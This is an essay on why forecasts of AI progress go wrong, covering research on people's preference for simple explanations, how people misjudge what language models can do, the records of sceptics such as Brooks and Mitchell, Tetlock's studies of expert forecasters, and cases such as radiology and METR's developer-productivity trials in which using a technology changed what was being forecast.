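People preferred the simple explanation in every case tested, but less strongly when causes were unreliable or the subject was social. If the same pattern holds for forecasts, people should oversimplify more when predicting what a machine will be able to do than when predicting how society will use it. A preference for simplicity would then explain errors about capability better than errors about adoption.

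Johnson and colleagues summarise an older, contrary result that is closer to forecasting. People who had to choose a trend line for a scatter of data points tended to pick lines that were too complicated, and believed these lines passed closer to the points even when the fit was equally good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasts go wrong because people extend the past along a straight line, although choosing a line for existing data is a different task from extending one into the future.

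### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

A preference for more detail can lead people to misjudge probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the probability of two events both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one. Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

The participants in one study included professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

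Lombrozo suggests that the invasion made the break seem more likely by explaining why it would happen. Tversky and Kahneman point out that examples of a specific category can be easier to imagine than examples of a broader one. It's hard to picture why two governments would suddenly break off relations until someone mentions an invasion.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, notes that each group saw only one of the statements. Nobody could therefore have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion, but no individual forecaster contradicted himself either. The longer statement included a plausible cause that the group shown the shorter one may not have thought of, so the mistake could be that that group's estimate was too low. Anyone using the forecasts still has much the same problem, because the averages can't both be right.

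According to *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases can disappear when a problem uses frequencies, such as "how many out of 100", instead of probabilities. The alien experiments suggest that frequencies alone are not always enough. Lombrozo's students knew how many of the 750 aliens had each disease and still favoured the single disease, until she also told them how many had both of the other diseases. Forecasters also have no obvious set of 100 cases to count for a diplomatic break or the arrival of human-level AI, because each happens at most once in the period they are considering.

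Detailed stories can also appeal to a preference for simplicity, because a story may have one starting cause and many consequences. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a laboratory will find a new training method, which has a 50% chance, and that five further developments will follow from it, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is plausible, but the chance that all of them happen is only about 16% (0.5 × 0.8⁵). Pacer and Lombrozo's participants treated a longer chain as no less simple than a shorter one. Someone who judges the story by its single starting cause may easily overlook how much the added steps lower its probability.

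*Burdensome Details* makes a similar point about an imagined futurist whose story includes China and an arms race. The futurist needs a separate reason to think the country will be China, however well China fits the rest of the story. This is a good reason to doubt the full story but a weaker reason to doubt its ending, because AI might come to do a general task by some other route. The chance of that outcome can therefore be well above 16%.

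### From diagnoses to dates

No participant in these experiments had to predict when a technological milestone would be reached. In nearly all of them, people diagnosed a patient or explained something that had already happened. *Inside Ockham's Razor* lists 11 earlier studies of preferences for simple or complex explanations, and all concern explanations rather than forecasts. Johnson and colleagues came closest to technology, with experiments about robots, clocks and toys, but participants had to say what caused a robot's behaviour, not when robots would be able to do something new. Tversky and Kahneman asked forecasters about the future, but their questions concerned diplomacy.

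A simple explanation can make a forecast date too early or too late. Even if people strongly prefer simple explanations, we can't tell which way their forecasts err without knowing which explanation they have in mind.

Researchers could directly test whether simple explanations make people's predicted dates less accurate. They could show forecasters the record of an unnamed old technology up to a certain year and ask when it reached some later milestone. Half of the forecasters would read an account that attributes the technology's progress to one cause, and the other half would read an equally long account that gives several causes. If the one-cause group's dates were less accurate across many technologies, this would be much better evidence than more experiments in which people diagnose aliens. The technologies would have to be obscure enough that nobody recognised them, and would have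 to include some that never reached the milestone.

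## Simple accounts of AI and the forecasting errors blamed on them

Checking the simple accounts of AI used in past forecasts requires no new experiment. Two critics have collected many of them. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) lists seven errors in an essay that begins with a news story about robots taking half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. Both critics expected slower progress than the people they criticised, so their own forecasts need checking too.

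### One scale for every ability

If intelligence is a single quantity, a forecaster only needs to know how far machines have come and how fast they are improving. MIRI describes people who estimate what share of human abilities software can match and how quickly it is catching up, and cites I. J. Good's 1970 work as an example. Good made his failed forecast for about 1994 in the same year.

An estimate of how much of human ability machines have mastered depends heavily on how someone divides up those abilities. Suppose machines can play every board game but can't do any housework. They would score 90% on a list of nine games and one household job, and 10% on a list of one game and nine household jobs. MIRI objects that nobody knows the right list or how much each item should count. Mitchell goes further and denies that skill at a narrow task lies on a continuum with general intelligence.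 She thinks machines have always lacked common sense.

Her criticism has had mixed success. In mid-2021 she included conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and ChatGPT came out about a year and a half later. Language models also gained many abilities at once, as we would expect if those abilities share a cause. But their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded far more often at some kinds of research work than at others.

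People seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than they are. In the experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Someone who expects this will treat a high score in one subject as good evidence of ability in all the others.

### The first step

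People also treat an early success as proof that the rest is near. Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He objected to the belief that researchers had been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement was progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

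Self-driving cars are the best example of these errors. In 1987 a team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. By 2016, Business Insider had predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million within a year. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, checks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those had come true.

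*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, argues that some problems emerge only gradually because engineers have to solve the easy parts before they can discover the hard ones. For example, a driverless car has to be able to stay in its lane before it can drive far enough to meet a fire crew blocking the street. Once driverless taxis were on the roads, people began putting traffic cones on their bonnets to confuse them, and one taxi drove into wet concrete.

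Even without such surprises, an impressive demonstration can leave most of the work undone. If a car handles 99% of junctions correctly and a typical trip has 100 junctions, it will complete only 37% of trips without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99% of trips without a mistake, it must handle 99.99% of junctions correctly, so engineers still have to make its errors a hundred times rarer.

However, some first steps do lead to further progress. Mitchell's examples of achievements that people called a first step include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue's method was of little use outside games like chess. GPT-3's successors used much the same basic method with more data, computing power and further training, and they can now do research tasks that take people hours. Dreyfus's argument shows that an early success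 doesn't prove that the remaining problems will soon be solved, but it doesn't give us a way to identify which successes are dead ends. To do that, a forecaster has to ask whether the method that produced the success could also solve the remaining problems.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

When a person does something well, we can usually guess what else they can do. In Brooks's example, anyone who can describe a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that a three-month-old can't play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the description without any of this knowledge. Brooks thinks people hear how a machine performs on one task and assume it has the competence a person would need to perform that well.

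The words researchers use make this more likely. Mitchell borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell says the names of benchmarks cause the same problem. After machines beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

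This account can make forecasts too late as well as too early. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, people once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking before it could play chess, and until recently almost anyone would have said that a top mark in a school biology exam required substantial reasoning. Someone who believes this will predict too late a date for a machine to pass the exam, because the machine may find another way to pass. After it passes, the same person may predict too early a date for everything else. Some experts who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem made the first mistake, because they thought the task required a mathematician's creativity.

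A more specific version of the account assumes that tasks easy for people are easy for machines. Andrew Ng said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thought Ng vastly underestimated the difficulty of unconscious perception, for reasons close to Moravec's paradox. Ng's rule has held up fairly well for recognising speech and describing pictures, but it looks worse if "mental task" includes deciding where to step on a cluttered staircase.

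### Experiments on how people generalise

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make this kind of inference. People recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw the model's answer to a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to arithmetic.

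For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't affect their estimate for an arithmetic question. So the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

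People may get worse results from a more capable model if they misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. If users see that the first model is limited, they will give it only arithmetic and it will always be right. If they assume that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal amounts of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it will be wrong a third of the time.

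The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing their answers with BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last. But it scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392, a small difference given that the beliefs were estimated and the test used 500 sampled pairs of questions. The result supports the idea that people can become overconfident in strong models, but not that they would generally be better off with weak ones.

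Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). ChatGPT got 82% right and people averaged 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. Other participants then predicted how either a random person or ChatGPT would do. As problems got harder for humans, predictions fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person, but accurate predictions for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

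In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would get 72% right overall, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. When the AI had a name and humanlike behaviour, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough.

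The same habit can make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes made by a parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy, while others were stranger. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

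Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest that Vafa and colleagues' participants so often left their estimates unchanged because people think ability in mathematics goes with ability in physics but not with ability in literature. In a model of a technology that improves over time, they find that judging it by how hard tasks are for humans first delays its adoption and later leads people to use it for too many tasks. This resembles the pattern of forecasts that are too late before a test result and too early after it. A researcher interviewed for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms* suggests that developers could train AI partly to be good at what people expect it to be good at.

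These experiments are closer to AI forecasting than the experiments with alien diseases, but participants predicted what an existing system could do, not when a future one would do more. The systems were GPT-4 or older, and people with more experience of AI may generalise better.

### One curve, or one more winter

Some people expect AI to keep improving at its recent rate, and others expect it to stall because it has stalled before. Brooks calls the first expectation "exponentialism" and blames it for the belief that AI will overtake humans and begin improving itself in 2029. His counterexample is the storage on a $400 iPod, which doubled four times, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 by 2007. At that rate, an iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year held 256 and cost more. Once people could carry all their music, they had little reason to pay for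 more space.

Gordon Moore had only four data points when he proposed Moore's law in 1965, and the trend lasted about fifty years, whereas a trend Brooks based on five points ended at once. A good fit to a few points is therefore weak evidence of how long a trend will last. Brooks advises asking whether there is a physical limit, whether customers will keep paying, and whether anything drives steady growth. He thought nothing drove such growth in AI, and he called the success of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years. That now looks wrong, since developers have kept improving such networks for another nine years, and METR's time horizons have recently grown faster than before.

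The belief in another collapse also has precedents. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters. McDermott warned in 1984 that funding might collapse within five years, and a winter began about five years later. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the cycle was likely to continue. No such collapse has happened since, though she gave no date and could still be right. But two winters are even fewer data points than Brooks had for the iPod, and someone who expects a third needs a reason to think the causes of the first two still apply.

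Mitchell also quoted forecasts she considered optimistic. In one, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that within decades computers would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem five years later. Altman's larger claim is still unproven, but his forecast about discoveries was, if anything, too cautious.

Brooks places more trust in Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. One example is GPS, which the US military nearly cancelled several times and which now helps synchronise the electrical grid. But the law doesn't specify when the short run ends, so people can explain slow progress by saying the short run isn't over and fast progress by saying the long run has begun. They therefore can't use the law to predict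 a date.

### The sceptics' own forecasts

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In mid-2026, he ruled early on seven of them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. The table shows four of his predictions and their status in his 2026 reviews.

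| Prediction | Date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | no earlier than 2028 | Waymo, the leading service, was in five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major city | no earlier than 2032 | Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years early, with remote human help |
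| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | no earlier than 2028 | No robot had reliably shown even one of the tasks |
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models |

Brooks says that his predictions have held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic". His record on robots and cars is much better than that of the executives he criticised. But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. If robots begin helping elderly people in 2060, his forecast of 2028 will still count as correct. Brooks also scores his own forecasts. He doesn't count Waymo's early success as a miss, because remote staff sometimes help the cars. He counts language models as something beyond deep learning, even though he explains that developers build them from deep networks.

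His expectations for software have been less accurate. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes, and that AI was therefore a long way from improving its own code. The claim about understanding code was fair at the time, but nine years later OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

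Sceptics have simple accounts of language models, too, the best known being that a model only predicts the next word. Brooks uses a version of it in his January 2026 scorecard. He writes that models have learned which words are likely to follow one another, not facts about the world, and concludes that they will keep making things up. He expects developers to get useful products over the next decade by surrounding models with controls, and doubts that more training will necessarily help.

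Brooks is right that models invent things. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using Apple software functions that didn't exist. Checking has been important to AI's successes in mathematics, but more training has also helped. OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results after an upgrade to a model that predicted text better. The phrase "predicts the next word" describes a model's output and part of its training. It doesn't set a limit on what the model can do, because predicting the next line of a new proof well requires some way of telling which lines are likely to be valid.

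*Status Quo Engines AI essay* compares AI to physics students Richard Feynman met in Brazil in 1951, who could recite laws and solve the types of problem they had practised but understood little. The essay concludes that AGI is extremely unlikely by 2043. It is too early to check that forecast, but AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, which a rote learner shouldn't be able to do, so the comparison already looks wrong for mathematics.

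*The AI Progress Paradox* is more careful. In 2023 it put AGI "decades" away and argued that enlarging language models would not be enough to reach it. It noted that the tasks AI had mastered needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace and took a qualified person only a few minutes. METR has since measured AI completing tasks that take people many hours, so the limit on task length has largely gone. The lack of background knowledge remains a plausible reason why AI does worse at real work than on tests. The essay also warned that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly soon, which then happened.

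### Simple stories and simple rules

The best evidence that relying on one idea harms forecasts comes from politics and economics. From 1987 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 experts. Experts typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or increasing its strength at the next election. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

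Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking mattered more to the accuracy of their forecasts than their qualifications or politics. He called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combined many sources and methods "foxes". Hedgehogs liked to keep their analysis "simple and elegant" and often called outcomes certain or impossible. They did worse than random guessing, while foxes did somewhat better.

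Yet a very simple method, predicting more of the same, also beat the average expert. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, interprets Tetlock's results as showing that extending each case's own trend beat every group of experts, though Gardner and Tetlock say that foxes sometimes beat extrapolation. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book on the study, complains that Tetlock never examined whether the foxes' success conflicts with research supporting simple rules of thumb.

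A hedgehog's single big idea and an extrapolation rule are simple in different ways, so evidence about one need not conflict with evidence about the other. Anyone who applies the rule to the same past figures gets the same forecast, and the forecast changes when the figures do. Getting a date from a big idea takes judgement. Two people who both believe that intelligence is a single scale can give dates fifty years apart, and either can explain away a missed date without giving up the idea.

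Tetlock measured how readily his experts changed their minds. When events surprised them, foxes revised their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that their own earlier statements required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If an expert should have lowered a probability from 70% to 30%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 46% and a typical hedgehog to about 62%.

The hedgehogs' errors also went in different directions. Their average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as good as the foxes' average. Suppose one hedgehog gives an event a 90% chance and another, with the opposite theory, gives it 10%. Whatever happens, their Brier scores will average 0.41, while the average of their forecasts, 50%, will score a better 0.25. Averaging would not have helped so much if simple theories had biased all the hedgehogs in the same direction, and it would help AI forecasters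 less if most of them believed the same story.

Making forecasts more complex doesn't reliably reduce errors, either. Tetlock asked some experts to divide a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios. Their probabilities should have added up to 1, but came to 1.58 on average and 2.09 for the foxes. Even after the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 1, the exercise had made the foxes about as inaccurate as the hedgehogs. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers that compared simple and complex forecasting methods, and found that complexity increased errors by 27% on average in the 25 papers that gave figures. They call a method simple if decision-makers can easily understand it, so a simple method can still include more than one cause. Complexity sometimes helps, and in Tetlock's study fairly complex statistical models beat both the experts and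 the simple rules.

Tetlock's results don't show that simplicity itself made the hedgehogs inaccurate, because the hedgehogs were also more confident and slower to change their minds, and the study can't separate these traits. The economist John Cochrane, in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011), argues that a forecast often does harm because people plan as if only one future were possible. He defends using simple principles to judge what a policy tends to do when other things stay the same, which is a different task from predicting a date.

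Simple rules also have a good record in AI, including in the 2022 tournament and in predicting the year a computer would beat the world chess champion. But nobody has past measurements of how well machines do a whole job, so forecasters who start from a benchmark can use a rule only to predict the score. To predict how well a machine will do the job, they also need an account of what the score means, and the success of extrapolation is no evidence that their account is right.

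## How a technology in use changes the task that was forecast

Someone who knew exactly what machines will be able to do in 2035 could still misjudge when they would take over a job. People change a job once a machine helps with it, and they also change what they want from the machine. The evidence that these changes make forecasts less accurate comes mostly from case histories, some of which support the claim much better than others.

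### Uses nobody planned

Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use his radio where nobody could run a wire, mainly to send messages to and from ships. He thought his customers would be navies, steamship companies and newspapers, and that they would want their messages kept private. When somebody proposed broadcasting to the public, a future leader of the industry could think of only Sunday sermons as a regular use for it.

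The economist Nathan Rosenberg collects many such stories in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. In another, patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. A laser was indeed no use for telephone calls until engineers had good optical fibres to carry its light. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

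Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw little demand for computers in 1949, when a computer was a roomful of unreliable vacuum tubes. Rosenberg thinks Watson was roughly right about that machine but failed to foresee how much better it would get. That error is about capability rather than use. Radio is a better example of changing use, because Marconi understood the technology but misjudged what people would want from it.

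Rosenberg blames people's failure to foresee new uses on a habit of treating a new technology as a way to fill gaps in an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, people thought of railways as a way to reach places where the ground was unsuitable for canals. This is also a very simple account of what a railway is for, so a preference for simplicity may partly explain the failure.

According to Brooks in MIT Technology Review, the US military began the GPS satellite navigation system in 1978 to deliver munitions precisely, but did not use it for that until 1991. Farmers now use it to decide which seed to plant in which part of a field. Someone who had correctly predicted the 1991 use would still have missed most of what GPS is used for today.

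### Rebuilding the factory

Factory owners could buy electric power from the early 1880s, but by 1910 only 25% of American factories used it. Twenty years later, 75% did. Productivity gains did not become significant until the 1920s, about forty years after the first dynamos.

If adoption followed an ordinary S-shaped curve, in which the odds that a factory uses electricity grow by the same factor each year, the share of factories using it was 10% in 1900, 25% in 1910, 50% in 1920, 75% in 1930 and 90% in 1940. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted when the technology would arrive and still been decades wrong about when a typical factory would use it.

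The delay arose largely because owners usually had to redesign the whole factory to benefit fully from electricity, and it took decades of experiment to learn how best to arrange the machines. Owners of working steam-powered plants were also reluctant to scrap them. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper Rosenberg quotes, found that the early adopters were mainly new industries building their first plants, such as tobacco and electrical machinery. Older industries had to wait for their buildings to wear out.

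AI needs less rebuilding of this kind. Brooks notes that a company can distribute new software at almost no cost, whereas many factories still run on a type of controller that dates from 1968. People can use a language model on the computers they already have, but they may still have to reorganise their work around it, and nobody knows whether that will take a few years or several decades.

### Radiologists after ten years

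In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told an audience in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now." According to the fuller quotation in Inside Story, he said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice.

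Hinton's prediction has held up better than his advice. Smithsonian Magazine credits him with foreseeing AI that matches or exceeds doctors' performance. By early 2026, US regulators had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, whose author works for a company that sells such tools.

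Yet the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 positions, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton now calls his forecast "way early" and gives two reasons for the error. One is that hospitals order more scans when reading them becomes faster and cheaper. The other is that he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't much like people and had found a job only reading scans.

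Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster, which fits the claim that a technology changes the work. The population was also ageing, and more people had health insurance. If the number of radiologists rose by the full 10% over the same period, each was handling about 14% more cases (1.25/1.10), so demand rose faster than output per radiologist. Some of that increase in output may be due to harder work, since one former radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his colleagues were burning out.

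The second reason doesn't fit the claim, because radiologists were already advising other doctors, monitoring patients and carrying out procedures in 2016. Hinton left these tasks out of his forecast, so it is at least as good an example of an oversimplified account as of a technology changing the task.

The law also affects when AI can replace radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace a great many radiologists with AI. If he is right, predicting when AI will replace radiologists largely means predicting when the rules will change. But Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow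 radiologists down, because they have to check everything it flags.

### After chess and Go

Some early researchers treated playing great chess as a sign of general intelligence, but when computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, few people concluded that machines had become generally intelligent. This habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it is called the AI effect. Brooks wrote in 2017 that these programs did not know they were playing a game, and that a small change in the rules would have disrupted their play.

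Dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was partly a reasonable response to evidence, since chess turned out not to require the abilities people had expected. But changing the test makes old forecasts hard to judge. Suppose someone in 1960 had predicted general machine intelligence for 1997, meaning a machine that could beat the world chess champion. That forecast would have been exactly right by the standard of 1960 and badly wrong by the standard of 1997.

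The standard can also become easier. In January 2026 the investment firm Sequoia Capital announced that AGI had arrived, and defined it as "the ability to figure things out". Liu, in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, objected that ChatGPT had called a real diplomatic crisis over Greenland a fabrication, even after he gave it news reports. A forecast of AGI in 2033 was several years too late by Sequoia's definition, but nobody can judge it yet by the survey definition of HLMI. Sequoia is a large investor in OpenAI, so it has a financial reason to prefer a definition that existing products meet.

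Written criteria keep the standard fixed, but people may lose interest in them before anyone meets them. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The answer depends on what Bostrom means by AGI at the time, so the standard can change.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test how well programmers who already use AI can judge its effects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large, well-established open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

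Afterwards the developers estimated how much AI had helped. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) discuss this trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

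| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| First trial, measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 119 |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 82 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 96 |

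In the first trial, the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and they barely changed their minds after doing the work. The result applies to a narrow group, since they knew their own code extremely well and over half had never used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. But it is good evidence that users can badly misjudge a tool.

The second trial suggests that AI had begun to save time, although the intervals around both estimates include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

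Experts had predicted how much time AI would save developers compared with working without it. Within months, so many developers had changed their habits that METR could no longer measure that comparison properly. This is some of the clearest evidence that using a technology can undermine a forecast about it.

The developers' choice of tasks changed as well. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold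 gain in value on two or more questions, and METR was confident that the two whose published work it could inspect had overstated the gain.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which stops people from choosing the work that suits AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people using the newer model Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight. This comparison is between two AI models, so it doesn't measure how long the work would take without AI.

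### Forecasts that change what happens

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led Oedipus's father to abandon him and so helped cause the father's death. Predictions about AI can have this effect by influencing investment. Companies that expect powerful AI soon are borrowing to build data centres. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a Federal Reserve report of November 2026 that puts debt issued for advanced computing at over $680 billion, five times the 2023 total. More computing power should bring better AI sooner, so predicting an early date may help make the prediction come true. But if profits arrive late and lenders lose patience, the borrowing could lead to a slump that delays AI.

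Forecasts can also influence students. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists will deter medical students and worsen the shortage. So far there is little sign of this. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* reports that American hospitals filled 97.6% of 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, compared with 98.4% of 1,210 the year before. The share fell slightly, but the number of trainees rose by about 20. Applications have fallen since 2023, but the figures don't show why. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, they would now be missing several years of new radiologists and would have a stronger reason to automate.

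A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that AI systems able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue "and we don't slow down". If governments slow development in response to such warnings, the systems will not arrive by the forecast date. The forecast will then look wrong to anyone who ignores the condition, even though it had the effect its author wanted.

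David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes why it is hard for governments to decide when to act on a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised relying less on foresight and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

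A predicted date affects whether regulating too early or too late seems the greater risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that lawmakers should first require transparency from AI companies, then use what they learn to write stricter laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accepts that laws are hard to undo, but objects that Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves very little time to gather evidence. The objection is sound if Amodei's date is right, but if that date is ten years too early, strict laws passed now might be badly suited to the AI that eventually arrives.

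### Whether AI has to wait for people

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will transform society, but that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but companies still have to run clinical trials that take years. They want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

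Two of the three had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. A 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be why people read it, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

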